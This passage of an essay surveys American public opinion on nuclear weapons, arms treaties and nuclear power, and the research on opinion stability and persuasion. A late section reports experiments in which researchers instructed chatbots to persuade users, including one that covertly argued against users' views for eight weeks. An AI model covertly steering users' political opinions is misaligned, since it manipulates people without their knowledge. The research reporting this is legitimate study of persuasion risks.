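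Once the tests went underground, most people stopped thinking about them. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer describes how public involvement with nuclear weapons sank very low from 1963 to the late 1970s.

### The missile defense that most people thought they had

The confidence in a defense against nuclear weapons that interviewers found in 1946 lasted for decades. Graham reports that from 1945 through the 1980s, most Americans believed such a defense was technically possible. By the 1960s, many thought the country already had one against missiles.

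An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) would destroy an incoming missile or its warhead in flight. The United States had none ready for use when NORC asked about them in June 1964. Only 6 percent of people knew this, and the rest either were mistaken or said they didn't know. Fifty-five percent thought a defense against enemy missiles was already possible. Graham concludes from this survey and polls in 1969 and 1979 that most people believed the country had a working missile defense. Most also thought the Soviet Union had one.

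In September 1967 Robert McNamara, Lyndon Johnson's Secretary of Defense, announced a limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. Richard Nixon redesigned it in 1969 to protect missile bases. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which strictly limited such systems. The United States completed one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

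On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan launched what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". *The President's Strategic Defense Initiative* (Caldwell, 1985) describes it as a research program to find out whether an effective, non-nuclear missile defense could be ready within 20 to 30 years. A paper from about 1985, which the Reagan Library (2024) has put online, cites a poll in which 60 percent believed that the United States already had a defense against a Soviet nuclear attack. The paper was written to promote SDI and doesn't name the pollster, but the figure fits the earlier surveys.

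The same paper reports that 83 percent did not know of the ABM Treaty. That number probably comes from a February 1985 survey by the Republican pollster Arthur Finkelstein, since in Graham's ranking of what people knew, awareness of the treaty in that survey was about 17 percent. Finkelstein asked whether people knew that their government had signed a treaty with Moscow "not to protect Americans" from Soviet missiles. Someone who knew the treaty well might not have recognized it from that description. When another firm described the treaty more neutrally that September, about a third said they had heard of it.

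### Whether support for a defense depended on the mistake

A false belief that the country already had a defense could have raised or lowered support for building one. People might have approved because they thought the technology worked, or they might have seen no need to pay for it again. The pro-SDI paper evidently assumed that the truth would help the program, since Americans who learned they were undefended might demand a defense.

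The polls show that people could support building a missile defence without falsely believing that one already existed. In June 1968 the Opinion Research Corporation told people that the government had announced the start of a limited ABM program, costing about $5 billion over five years. This wording implied that the system was not finished, yet 63 percent rated the program as desirable. When interviewers described a bigger program costing $40 billion, 43 percent did. The price seems to have mattered more than whether a system already existed.

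In 1964 most people also supported a missile defense that would let most missiles through. In NORC's survey that year, 89 percent favored a system that would shoot down nearly all the missiles attacking a city, and 78 percent favored one that would stop only about one in three. By 1968 only 42 percent favored a system that would stop half. A different firm conducted the later survey, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but support for a partial defense had clearly fallen.

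Much of this support was shallow. In a May 1969 survey for the Nixon White House, at least 70 percent said Congress should approve the president's limited system. That same month, Gallup first asked people whether they had heard of the ABM program and whether they had an opinion about it. Seventy-two percent had heard of it, but only 41 percent had an opinion. More of them were for it than against it, but even if all had been in favor, that would leave at least 29 percent of the public who would have backed the system when asked directly but would not have claimed to have an opinion, and many of their answers were probably nonattitudes.

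People who followed the argument did change their views. Before the televised congressional hearings of 1969, well-educated Americans were more favorable to an ABM system than the general public, and afterward they were much more critical. Among the public as a whole, the share who thought a defense was impossible rose only from about 20 to about 30 percent. The hearings may have taught viewers about the technology, or opponents of the system may have persuaded them on other grounds.

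When a July 1985 ABC News and *Washington Post* poll gave people both sides' arguments about space-based weapons, only 41 percent approved of developing them. The question said that supporters thought the weapons could guarantee protection from nuclear attack, while opponents thought they would not work and would cost many billions of dollars. Supporters also had reasons other than protection. In a December 1986 poll, 37 percent of American supporters said that SDI would make the world safer or protect the West, 30 percent said that it would keep the United States ahead, and 13 percent said that it would be useful in bargaining. Only a quarter of opponents objected mainly because they thought it wouldn't work.

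None of these polls included a split-ballot experiment that told only some people that the United States had no missile defense. Without one, or a breakdown of support by belief, it is unclear how much the mistaken belief that the country had a defense affected support. Even in a more recent survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, only 31 percent said they were at least somewhat familiar with the American missile defense system, and their knowledge was not tested.

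### The freeze, with and without Soviet cheating

Most people who wanted an ABM system also seem to have welcomed a treaty to limit such systems. In September 1970, 69 percent favored such an agreement with Russia. The campaign for a nuclear freeze applied the same idea to the whole arms race. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, with each side able to check on the other.

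In a *New York Times*/CBS News poll in May 1982, about seven in ten Americans favored a nuclear freeze. That November, voters approved the proposal in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot.

In the same poll, support for a freeze rose to almost nine in ten if the two countries would end up about equal in nuclear strength. It fell to about three in ten if the Soviet Union would be somewhat stronger, and to fewer than one in five if either side could cheat without being caught.

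At least half of the people in the poll must have supported a freeze but not one that allowed undetected cheating. Those answers are consistent if they took "freeze" to mean that both countries would stop and that somebody would check, because the question about cheating then described a different agreement. They resemble the half of the public in 1955 who wanted to keep testing unless everyone stopped.

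The two sides disputed the facts that determined which figure better described support for the actual proposal. The campaigners said the superpowers were roughly equal and that satellites and other methods could detect most violations. The Reagan administration said a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages and that parts of it would be impossible to verify. A poll question that assumed either undetected cheating or equal strength therefore presupposed one side's case. In California, where voters had heard both sides during a campaign, the freeze won by only about 52 percent to 48.

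The seven in ten also included people who knew little about the proposal. According to Graham, about half the public was aware of the freeze. Supporters who were unaware of it may have been reacting to the idea of having fewer nuclear weapons, or to the word "freeze", which sounds simple and safe.

Friendlier feelings toward the Soviet Union can't explain the campaign's popularity. In NORC surveys, dislike of Russia peaked at 45 percent in 1982, the year of the ballots, and fell to 27.5 percent by 1986. Yet support for higher defense spending had already halved between 1980 and 1982. *Public mood*, a 1984 article in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, describes opinions of the Soviet Union as contradictory but the public as pragmatic and ready for more far-reaching arms control. Graham is wary of calling the public inconsistent, because people may be making a distinction that the analyst has missed.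 His caution seems right for the freeze, since people can dislike and distrust a rival and still want a deal that would limit its weapons.

Polls could still find more people opposed to arms agreements than in favour if the question mentioned distrust of the Soviets. In October 1987, 50 percent agreed that "because the Soviets will not keep their end of the bargain", the United States should not sign any agreements limiting nuclear arms, and 45 percent disagreed. The wording gave people a reason to agree, and some people agree with almost any statement. Two months later, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' intermediate-range missiles, with detailed inspections. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Scholars have since tested support for treaties more rigorously by randomly varying such conditions in their survey questions.

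### Whether the bomb was a good thing

Gallup has asked one general question about the bomb over a much longer period, which is whether its development was "a good thing or a bad thing". The results appear in Moore, in *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*:

| Year | Good thing | Bad thing | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| 1947 | 55% | 38% | 7% |
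| 1949 | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| 1990 | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| 1998 | 36% | 61% | 3% |

The share of people who called the bomb a good thing fell by 14 points between 1945 and 1947, and most of this first fall must have come from people changing their minds. Only about 2 or 3 percent of the adult population is new each year, so young people reaching adulthood could account for perhaps 6 points at most. Millions of servicemen had also come home, but they are unlikely to have been the bomb's harshest critics, since many believed it had saved them from having to invade Japan.

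The much longer fall after 1949 is harder to explain. People who were at least 21 in 1949 were 62 or older in 1990, when they made up about a fifth of American adults. If none of them had changed their minds, 59 percent of them would still have thought the bomb a good thing, and about 31 percent of younger adults would have had to agree to produce the overall 37 percent. That is entirely plausible, and new generations would then explain the whole decline. But it is just as possible that every age group stood at 37 percent in 1990, which would mean that many older people had changed their minds. Moore gives no breakdown by age, and there are no readings for the 41 years in between, so the published figures don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show whether the decline came with fallout, the Vietnam War or the freeze campaign, or happened gradually throughout.

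A person who calls the bomb a bad thing might still want the United States to keep it while others have it, so a question about who should have nuclear weapons comes closer to policy. *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World* (Kafura, 2020) reports that 66 percent of respondents in July 2020 said no country should be allowed to have them, the same share as in 2005 and slightly more than the 62 percent in 2010. Another 15 percent would allow them only for countries that already had them, and 11 percent only for the United States and its allies.

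For the newest comparable survey, Sagan and Sinclair asked 2,000 Americans in June 2024 the question *Fortune* magazine had used in the autumn of 1945, about how the United States should have used the bomb against Japan (*What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, 2024). In 2024, 36.7 percent said the country should not have used any atomic bombs, up from 14.4 percent in 2015 and about 4 percent in 1945. Only 19.4 percent chose what the United States did. New generations can't explain the 22-point rise since 2015, because only about 15 percent of adults had come of age in those nine years. Either many people changed their minds, or the two surveys reached different kinds of people.

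Sagan and Sinclair doubt that this was a firm moral objection. They reminded people who opposed any use of the bomb that Japan had not surrendered, and fewer than half then chose to end the war and let Japan keep its government. They asked people who preferred to demonstrate the bomb on an unpopulated area what they would do if that failed, and most accepted attacks on cities. After all the follow-up questions, 41.3 percent of the sample were willing to drop an atomic bomb on at least one city. But the article describes no such challenge to people who had chosen to bomb cities from the start, such as telling them that some senior American commanders later called the bombing unnecessary. The follow-ups could therefore raise support for using the bomb on a city but not lower it.

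## How scholars came to explain stable and changing opinion

By 1950 pollsters had five years of answers from Americans about the bomb, Russia and the United Nations. Political scientists began to argue over whether the answers showed that the public had fickle views on these subjects or hardly any views at all.

### Almond's moods

In *The American People and Foreign Policy* (1950), the political scientist Gabriel Almond argued that most Americans responded to foreign affairs with moods. He thought they knew too little about the subject to keep their reactions steady, so they ignored the world in quiet times, became frightened when a threat appeared and lost interest when it passed. He had more confidence in the attentive public, the minority who regularly follow an issue and to whom leaders have to defend their policies.

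Almond relied heavily on Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. The share of Americans who named a foreign problem rose from fewer than one in ten in October 1945 to about seven in ten in April 1948, soon after the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia.

But those answers measure salience, which can swing while views on policy stay the same. William Caspary made this objection in 1970, using a question about policy. NORC had repeatedly asked whether the United States should take an active part in world affairs or stay out. From the late 1940s, about two-thirds or more of respondents chose an active part each time.

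The nuclear surveys are also evidence against Almond's theory. Officials who expected hysteria after the Soviet test of 1949 made much the same assumption as he did, but the hysteria did not come. His theory explains public attention better than it explains opinion, since attention did collapse once nuclear tests moved underground in 1963.

### Thirteen people in twenty

Stable poll totals don't prove that individuals have stable opinions, or any opinions at all. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse used a panel study that interviewed the same Americans about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 65% took the same side both times, and 50% would have done so by chance. He estimated from voting records that 90% of members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

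Party loyalty was far more stable than any policy view. The most stable policy views were on school desegregation and jobs, and most of the least stable were on foreign policy. Converse thought opinions were less stable when a question was further from what people knew in their own lives. If he was right, polls about international agencies and atomic plants would tend to record unstable opinions.

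The panel had three rounds of interviews, so he could check whether changes in people's answers accumulated, as they would if people were really changing their minds. The changes did not accumulate, since a person's third answer could be predicted as well from the first as from the second.

He concluded that the only believable explanation for this pattern was that some people had a firm view and never changed it, while the rest answered at random each time. If 30 people in 100 have a firm view and 70 toss a coin, all of the 30 and half of the 70 will give the same answer twice, which makes 65 in 100, or thirteen in twenty. So on a typical question, more than two-thirds of the answers would be nonattitudes.

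Converse first tested this "black and white" model on a question about whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. He chose that question because it seemed the most likely to fit the model, and it fit almost perfectly. On the other questions, the model fit less well, and a few people seem to have really changed their minds.

Converse also found that a person's opinion on one issue was a poor guide to their opinion on another. The average correlation between views on different domestic issues, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, was 0.53 among candidates for Congress in 1958 and 0.23 among the public. Converse thought people could sincerely hold two conflicting opinions because they lacked the background knowledge that would have shown them the two were connected. This would explain why some people in 1946 expected other countries to get the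 bomb but reasoned as if they never would.

### Noise in the question or in the person

In 1975, Christopher Achen explained the same panel differently, arguing that vague questions could make stable opinions appear to change. A man who always mildly favors foreign aid, for example, might take a vague question to be about famine relief in one interview and about bribing dictators in the next, and give different answers.

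Achen's correction rests on this formula:

observed correlation = reliability × true stability

Reliability is the share of variation in answers that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. True stability is how closely people's real views at one interview match their real views at the next.

In an invented panel, answers correlate at 0.42 between the first and second interviews, 0.42 between the second and third, and 0.40 between the first and third. Noise lowers all three figures equally, because each compares two noisy answers. Real change lowers the last one more, because views have had twice as long to change. Dividing 0.40 by 0.42 removes the noise and gives a true stability of 0.95 from one interview to the next. The reliability of the answers is then 0.42 / 0.95, or 0.44. On this reading, people's views hardly changed, and more than half of the variation in their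 answers was noise.

Steady opinions and bad questions would therefore also produce the pattern that Converse took as a sign of guessing. But the formula can't show that Converse was wrong. In his imaginary public, 30 people have firm opinions and 70 answer by tossing a coin. On an evenly divided question, the correlation between any two interviews is 0.30. The formula divides 0.30 by 0.30 and gives a true stability of 1, which would mean perfectly stable opinions, even though 70 percent of this public has no opinion.

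Other evidence is needed to tell whether the noise in survey answers comes from people's ignorance or from the questions. Achen found that educated and politically interested people gave answers about as noisy as everyone else's. Ignorance doesn't easily explain that, so he attributed the noise to the questions.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder took another approach in 2008. They averaged many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, so that much of the noise would cancel out. The averages were far more stable than single answers, and with enough questions they came close to the stability of party loyalty. The invented panel shows why. With *k* questions that each have a reliability of *r*, the reliability of the average is:

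*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For ten questions, each with a reliability of 0.44, this comes to 4.4 / 4.96, or 0.89. The observed correlation between two interviews would double, from 0.42 to 0.84, although nobody's views had become firmer.

An average of answers to ten questions, however, measures a general leaning rather than an opinion on a particular proposal, such as a treaty. Someone who has never thought about gene drives may have felt the same way about the United Nations, scientists and big companies for thirty years. She might improvise her answer on a gene-drive treaty, as Converse would say, from attitudes as stable as Achen and his successors claim.

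### How a public can be steadier than its members

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro accepted that individuals often give unreliable answers to polls but thought the public as a whole was still sensible. In *The Rational Public* (1992), they used half a century of repeated poll questions to argue that collective opinion usually changes slowly, and normally because an event or new information gives people a reason to change their minds.

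Converse's imaginary public can show how this might work. Of the 30 people with firm views, suppose 24 favor a treaty and 6 oppose it. The 70 coin-tossers split 35 to 35, so a poll finds 59 percent in favor. Then the other country cheats on an earlier agreement, and 6 of the firm supporters turn against the treaty. The coin-tossers split evenly again, so the poll now finds 53 percent in favor. Both times, the coin-tossers pulled the total toward 50 percent, which hid how lopsided opinion was among people with firm views. But they added no false movement, since the 6-point fall matches the 6 people who changed their minds.

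Mistakes cancel out only if they are random. In the 1960s most Americans thought they already had a missile defense, and a mistake that most people share doesn't cancel out. A slanted question has a similar effect because it pushes people who would otherwise answer at random toward the same answer. Page and Shapiro knew this, and part of their book is about governments misleading the public. Their evidence supports the claim that opinion responds to the information people are given, which may be false.

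Graham reached similar conclusions from the nuclear surveys, where he found opinion mostly stable from 1945 onward. He went further than Page and Shapiro by proposing two worlds of opinion. The general public pays attention in short bursts and responds to events directly through the news. An elite of less than 10 percent of the public changes its views faster, as press coverage, government policy and intellectual fashion change. Officials mostly hear from this elite and mistake its views for everyone's. Graham put the attentive public at 25 to 40 percent, depending on the issue, and found no sign that opinions passed from the elite through this group to everyone else.

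The party split over nuclear testing during the 1956 campaign, which is in his own record, looks like an exception to that last claim.

### Receiving a message, then accepting it

John Zaller tried to explain when people follow leaders and when they don't. He described his book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), as "essentially a synthesis and extension" of two of Converse's early papers, according to Washington Monthly's *Remembering Philip Converse* (2015).

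In Zaller's model, a message changes someone's opinion only if the person first receives it, by noticing and understanding it, and then accepts it. Knowledge of politics affects these steps in opposite ways. Well-informed people come across more messages, but they also have more stored reasons to reject the ones that clash with their existing views. Multiplying the two chances gives the share who change. The figures here are invented:

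| Knowledge of politics | Receive the message | Accept it, if received | Change their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 15% | 14% |

Moderately informed people change their opinions most because they hear a good deal and are poorly equipped to resist it. But this depends on how widely the message spreads. If it reaches 95 percent of the least informed, as news of Hiroshima reached nearly everyone, 76 percent of that group change their opinions, more than in any other group. If only the best informed notice the message, only they can change. That fits the missile defense hearings of 1969, which mainly changed the views of well-educated people.

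Researchers can make the model fit almost any result if they pick the percentages afterward. It yields a definite prediction only when someone has measured who received the message.

Zaller thought answers were unstable because most people hold a mixture of reasons for and against a policy, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose a man has three reasons to support international control and two to oppose it, and each time he answers from one of them at random. He will say "support" 60 percent of the time, and two of his answers will match only 52 percent of the time. In a panel study, he would be indistinguishable from a guesser, though he has a real reason for every answer. This would also explain why wording affects answers, since a question that mentions "the secret" brings different reasons to mind than one that mentions inspectors.

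### Arguing people out of a treaty

Americans broadly support arms control but know little about it. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf surveyed 1,000 adults in the autumn of 2023 for *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (2024). Asked about New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, only 15 percent said they knew what it dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. Yet about 86 percent wanted to negotiate a replacement with Russia, and 88 percent wanted arms control talks with China. Smetana and colleagues suspected that politicians and experts could easily change these views, particularly by warning that the other side would cheat.

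Two split-ballot experiments had already tested how well public support for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons holds up when people hear the case against it. The treaty, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017, forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons, threaten to use them or help others build them. The American and Japanese governments both rejected it.

Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 Americans. One random group went straight to the question of whether the country should join. The other groups first read one of three government arguments against the treaty, or a message about the views of other people. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis with the original data and found no serious errors. These are the effects:

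| Message | Change in American support |
|---|---|
| Security: the country needs its weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 points |
| Institutions: the treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 points |
| Norms: the treaty would undermine the older treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | −8.4 points |
| Group: other people's opposition | −10.4 points |

Without any message, 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men favored joining, or about 65 percent overall. The argument about verification reduced support from a clear majority to slightly less than half. Each effect has a margin of error of almost 9 points, so the first two are reliable, but the norms argument may have had no effect.

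The messages barely changed people's general opposition to nuclear arms. Americans seem to have kept their attitude to the weapons while changing their minds about a treaty they had probably only just heard of. Both sides of the argument over Converse could cite this result, one for the stable attitude and the other for the changed opinion of the treaty.

The size of the effects looks like good evidence for Zaller, because people with few stored arguments gave way to the first one they read. But the three government messages did not work equally well, and the complaint about verification moved more than twice as many people as the one about norms. If people had simply been following their government, the reason it gave should not have mattered. Page and Shapiro would say that people were responding to reasons, as Americans had in 1982 when they stopped supporting the nuclear freeze if a poll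 question included the possibility of undetectable cheating.

Daarstad and colleagues also report that women responded most to the security argument (a fall of 28 points) and men to the argument about institutions (a fall of 17 points). Each of these groups had only about 120 people, so each effect has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The difference between the sexes should be tested in a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

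In Japan the same kinds of messages had no detectable effect. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, surveyed 1,333 people in August 2019. In the group that read no argument, 75 percent wanted Japan to join the treaty. Other groups read that the treaty might weaken the American nuclear protection Japan relies on, that it lacked effective verification, or that it might damage the older treaty. A fourth group read a made-up statistic that 74 percent of people who gave similar answers to other questions opposed joining. Support was between 72 and 75 percent in every group.

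Each group had about 265 people, so the margin of error on a difference between groups is around 7 points. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the 17- and 19-point falls in the United States, but not necessarily a small one.

Zaller's model can explain the contrast, because Japanese people learn about Hiroshima and Nagasaki from childhood and so remember many reasons to reject a case for nuclear weapons. Interviewing began on August 9, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, which probably made those reasons easier to recall. Support might have been somewhat softer in a survey taken in February. Even so, the Japanese result is a reason not to treat all public support for arms control as shallow.

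Neither experiment included a reply from the treaty's supporters. In a real campaign, they would have replied and might have won back some of the lost American support.

### Who delivers the message

According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China, meaning a leader with a record of toughness can make peace more easily than a known dove. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this on the American public. In the spring of 2017 they told 1,200 people about an imaginary president in 2027 facing a tense dispute with China over the Arctic. They randomly varied whether he was known as a hawk or a dove, and whether he withdrew troops and canceled military exercises or left things as they were.

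The conciliatory gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 points and of the hawk by 12. When Mattes and Weeks added that China had responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval, but the dove still lost some. People were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk.

The gesture was also one-sided, with China promising nothing in return. Americans have disliked that kind of restraint since 1946, but many of the same people have favored mutual agreements. The 35 points therefore don't measure how much a dove would lose by signing a treaty.

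*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains the hawk's advantage with a mathematical model of how the Senate approves arms treaties. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the other country were going to cheat, so senators learn little from her proposal about whether the treaty is safe. A hawk would propose one only if it were safe. The dove can still win approval by getting a hawkish senator with inside knowledge to endorse the treaty, but she usually has to agree to higher military spending elsewhere in return. Barack Obama won approval of New START in 2010 by 71 votes to 26 after agreeing to a major modernization of the nuclear arsenal. George W. Bush's treaty of 2002 passed by 94 to 0 with no such bargain.

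The model leaves voters out. Kreps and colleagues justify this with a Pew survey taken just before the 2010 vote, in which most Americans supported New START but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. This challenges Graham's view that majorities strongly influence arms control. The model also makes following an elite cue look more reasonable than it does in Almond or Converse, because a voter who can't judge a verification plan but trusts a hawk's endorsement of it is drawing the same inference as a busy senator.

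People also take cues from one another. In July 2014, during a war in Gaza, leaders of both American parties backed Israel, and the Senate passed a unanimous resolution blaming Hamas. Gallup found that 65 percent of Republicans but only 31 percent of Democrats thought Israel's actions justified, though the two groups should have agreed if the public simply followed its leaders. Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, use this case to argue that people start from their own principles and look to peers as well as politicians. In five survey experiments between 2014 and 2016, they found that cues from social peers were at least as strong as cues from political elites.

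The ban treaty experiments only partly support this. In the United States, the message about what other people thought moved support by 10 points, about as much as the weakest government argument and less than the two strongest. In Japan, it did not move support. The comparison put the group message at somewhat of a disadvantage, though, because it only reported others' opinions, while the government messages also gave reasons.

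How far a cue can move people also depends on what they already think. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine experiments on different international issues and found that the effect varied with how many people already agreed and with how far the parties had polarized. NORC had run into the first limit in 1945, when it told respondents that scientists expected the bomb to spread, which most respondents already expected.

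### How large effects are, and how long they last

Falls of 17 and 19 points are very large for a persuasion experiment. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on political advertisements during the 2016 American election campaign. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, regardless of who paid for it or who watched it. Those viewers already knew a great deal about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, whereas hardly anyone in the treaty experiment probably knew much about the ban.

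In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock extended the argument to policy issues. He found that information usually shifts people's opinions slightly in the direction it supports, and by similar amounts across different groups. If 70 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans favor a treaty, a good argument against it might lower support to 65 and 35 percent, leaving the two groups as far apart as before.

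Coppock's finding is hard to reconcile with Zaller's theory, because Zaller expected well-informed people to resist messages that clash with their views. If everyone were equally likely to accept a message they received, differences in opinion change would depend only on who received it. With a 20 percent chance of acceptance for everyone, the changes in the table above would be 2, 10 and 18 percent, so the best informed would change most, instead of the moderately informed. But Coppock's finding comes mainly from Americans, and his rule of similar effects would not have predicted the difference between the United States and Japan.

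Most survey experiments measure opinion minutes after people have read the message. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby went back to people who had read newspaper opinion articles and found that about half of the original effect remained after ten days, and most of that half after a month. Zaller's idea that people answer from whatever is on their minds can explain the part that disappears quickly. The part that lasts looks more like learning, which fits Page and Shapiro's explanation better.

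The effects of conversations with chatbots seem to fade at a similar rate. In one experiment, people discussed social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favorably or to give a balanced view. The favorable version moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions normally vary. Three weeks later, 60 percent of the effect remained (0.101 standard deviations). *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that talking to a chatbot made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident even when the chatbot took their side.

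However, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. The advantage may not come from tailoring the argument to each person. Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither personalized messages nor back-and-forth conversation did much better than a single generic message written by AI. This is consistent with Coppock's argument that people respond to information in much the same way.

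### Eight weeks of hints against one open argument

The social media test was part of a larger study that separates Zaller's two steps better than most experiments can. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they divided the voters at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

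Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Opinion on a plan to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the hints, which could easily have been chance, and by 21 points after the conversation.

Part of the problem was that people rarely heard the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four people in ten never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to give it more openings. But rarity can't explain the whole gap. The instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18, five times what Velez and colleagues found. The hints were also weaker.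 In a typical conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing probably widened the gap too. People who had the open conversation answered the questions immediately before and after it, while those in the other group might have heard their last hint weeks earlier. The effect of the hints was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous week. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, and those who talk about money a lot may differ from those who don't, but the decline is consistent with the effect fading over time.

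The chatbot could have pushed harder, but even with these restrained instructions, people were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The treaty experiments measured only the second of Zaller's steps, because everyone in them had just read the argument. If only one American in ten heard the complaint about verification, a 19-point fall among those people would lower national support by about 2 points. The national drop would come close to 19 points only if politicians and newspapers repeated the complaint for months in a public fight over the treaty.

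## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Survey experiments test how a paragraph or a conversation changes opinion, while nuclear accidents show how opinion changes when almost everyone hears alarming news at once about a technology that already supplies their electricity. On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though little radiation escaped. On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

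### Support for new American reactors came partway back

The Harris Poll had been asking Americans for years whether they were for or against "the building of more nuclear power plants". Before Three Mile Island, supporters led by 26 points, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. Just afterward, they led by 1 point. The lead grew to 19 points by August, disappeared twice in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. Changes in the lead exaggerate shifts in opinion, because each person who switches sides changes it by two. Opposition rose by about 7 points over the whole period.

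Harris also asked how safe nuclear plants were. In October 1978, 64 percent said "very safe" or "somewhat safe", and in the week after the accident, 67 percent did. People had become less keen on new plants, but they did not rate existing ones as less safe overall. Some may have been reassured because the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

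Question wording affected opposition to new plants more than the accident did. Opposition varied by 40 percentage points across twelve questions that mentioned safety. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt until safety questions were answered, but no more than 26 percent would have objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better standards.

After Three Mile Island, opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden but hardly at all in Japan and West Germany, and it may even have fallen in France, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*. Yet 76 percent of the French called the accident serious or catastrophic. Within a year, confidence in nuclear power in West Germany was higher than before the accident. Renn, in *Public responses to Chernobyl*, attributes this to the Iranian crisis of 1979 and the fear it caused about oil.

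American opposition to nuclear power grew strongly in the early 1980s, although there was no new accident. Rosa, a Washington State University researcher who analyzed 26 years of polls, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* that much of this growth coincided with the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe. The nuclear freeze campaign was also active in those years. Some of what looks like a lasting effect of Three Mile Island may therefore have been fear of nuclear weapons, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

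### Chernobyl, fallout and the undecided

The clearest before-and-after figures for Chernobyl come from two British polls taken two months apart. The share of people who wanted more nuclear power fell from 34 percent in March 1986 to 18 percent in May, while the share who wanted no new stations, or wanted the existing ones closed, rose from 53 to 75 percent. In West Germany, support for the national nuclear program fell from 52 percent in 1982 to 29 percent after Chernobyl, then recovered by nearly 10 points within the year. Because the first German figure is from four years before the accident, Chernobyl may not account for the whole fall.

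Hohenemser and Renn, in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, compared polls from eleven countries on whether people favored or opposed further developing nuclear power in their own country. After Chernobyl, opposition rose by 6 percentage points in the United States, 12 in France and about 30 in Finland and Greece. In Yugoslavia it rose from 42 to 78 percent and was still 66 percent a year later. Across the eleven countries, nearly half of the increase remained in 1987.

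Opposition rose more in countries where more fallout had landed. The correlation between a country's average radiation dose and its rise in opposition was 0.82 just after the accident and 0.79 a year later. Hohenemser and Renn concluded that most citizens had judged the danger fairly accurately, helped by reasonably good reporting of radiation levels.

That conclusion goes further than the data support. The correlation rests on about ten countries and has large exceptions. Opposition grew much less in Sweden than in Finland, for example, although Sweden received a higher average dose. Countries with more fallout also tended to take stronger precautions, such as banning the sale of milk and vegetables, and people may have reacted to the bans. A German survey that Renn describes makes it doubtful that individuals were responding to their own dose. Only 15 percent expected the fallout to harm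 their health, yet more than 70 percent wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear energy. People in the most contaminated areas changed their diets no more often than people elsewhere.

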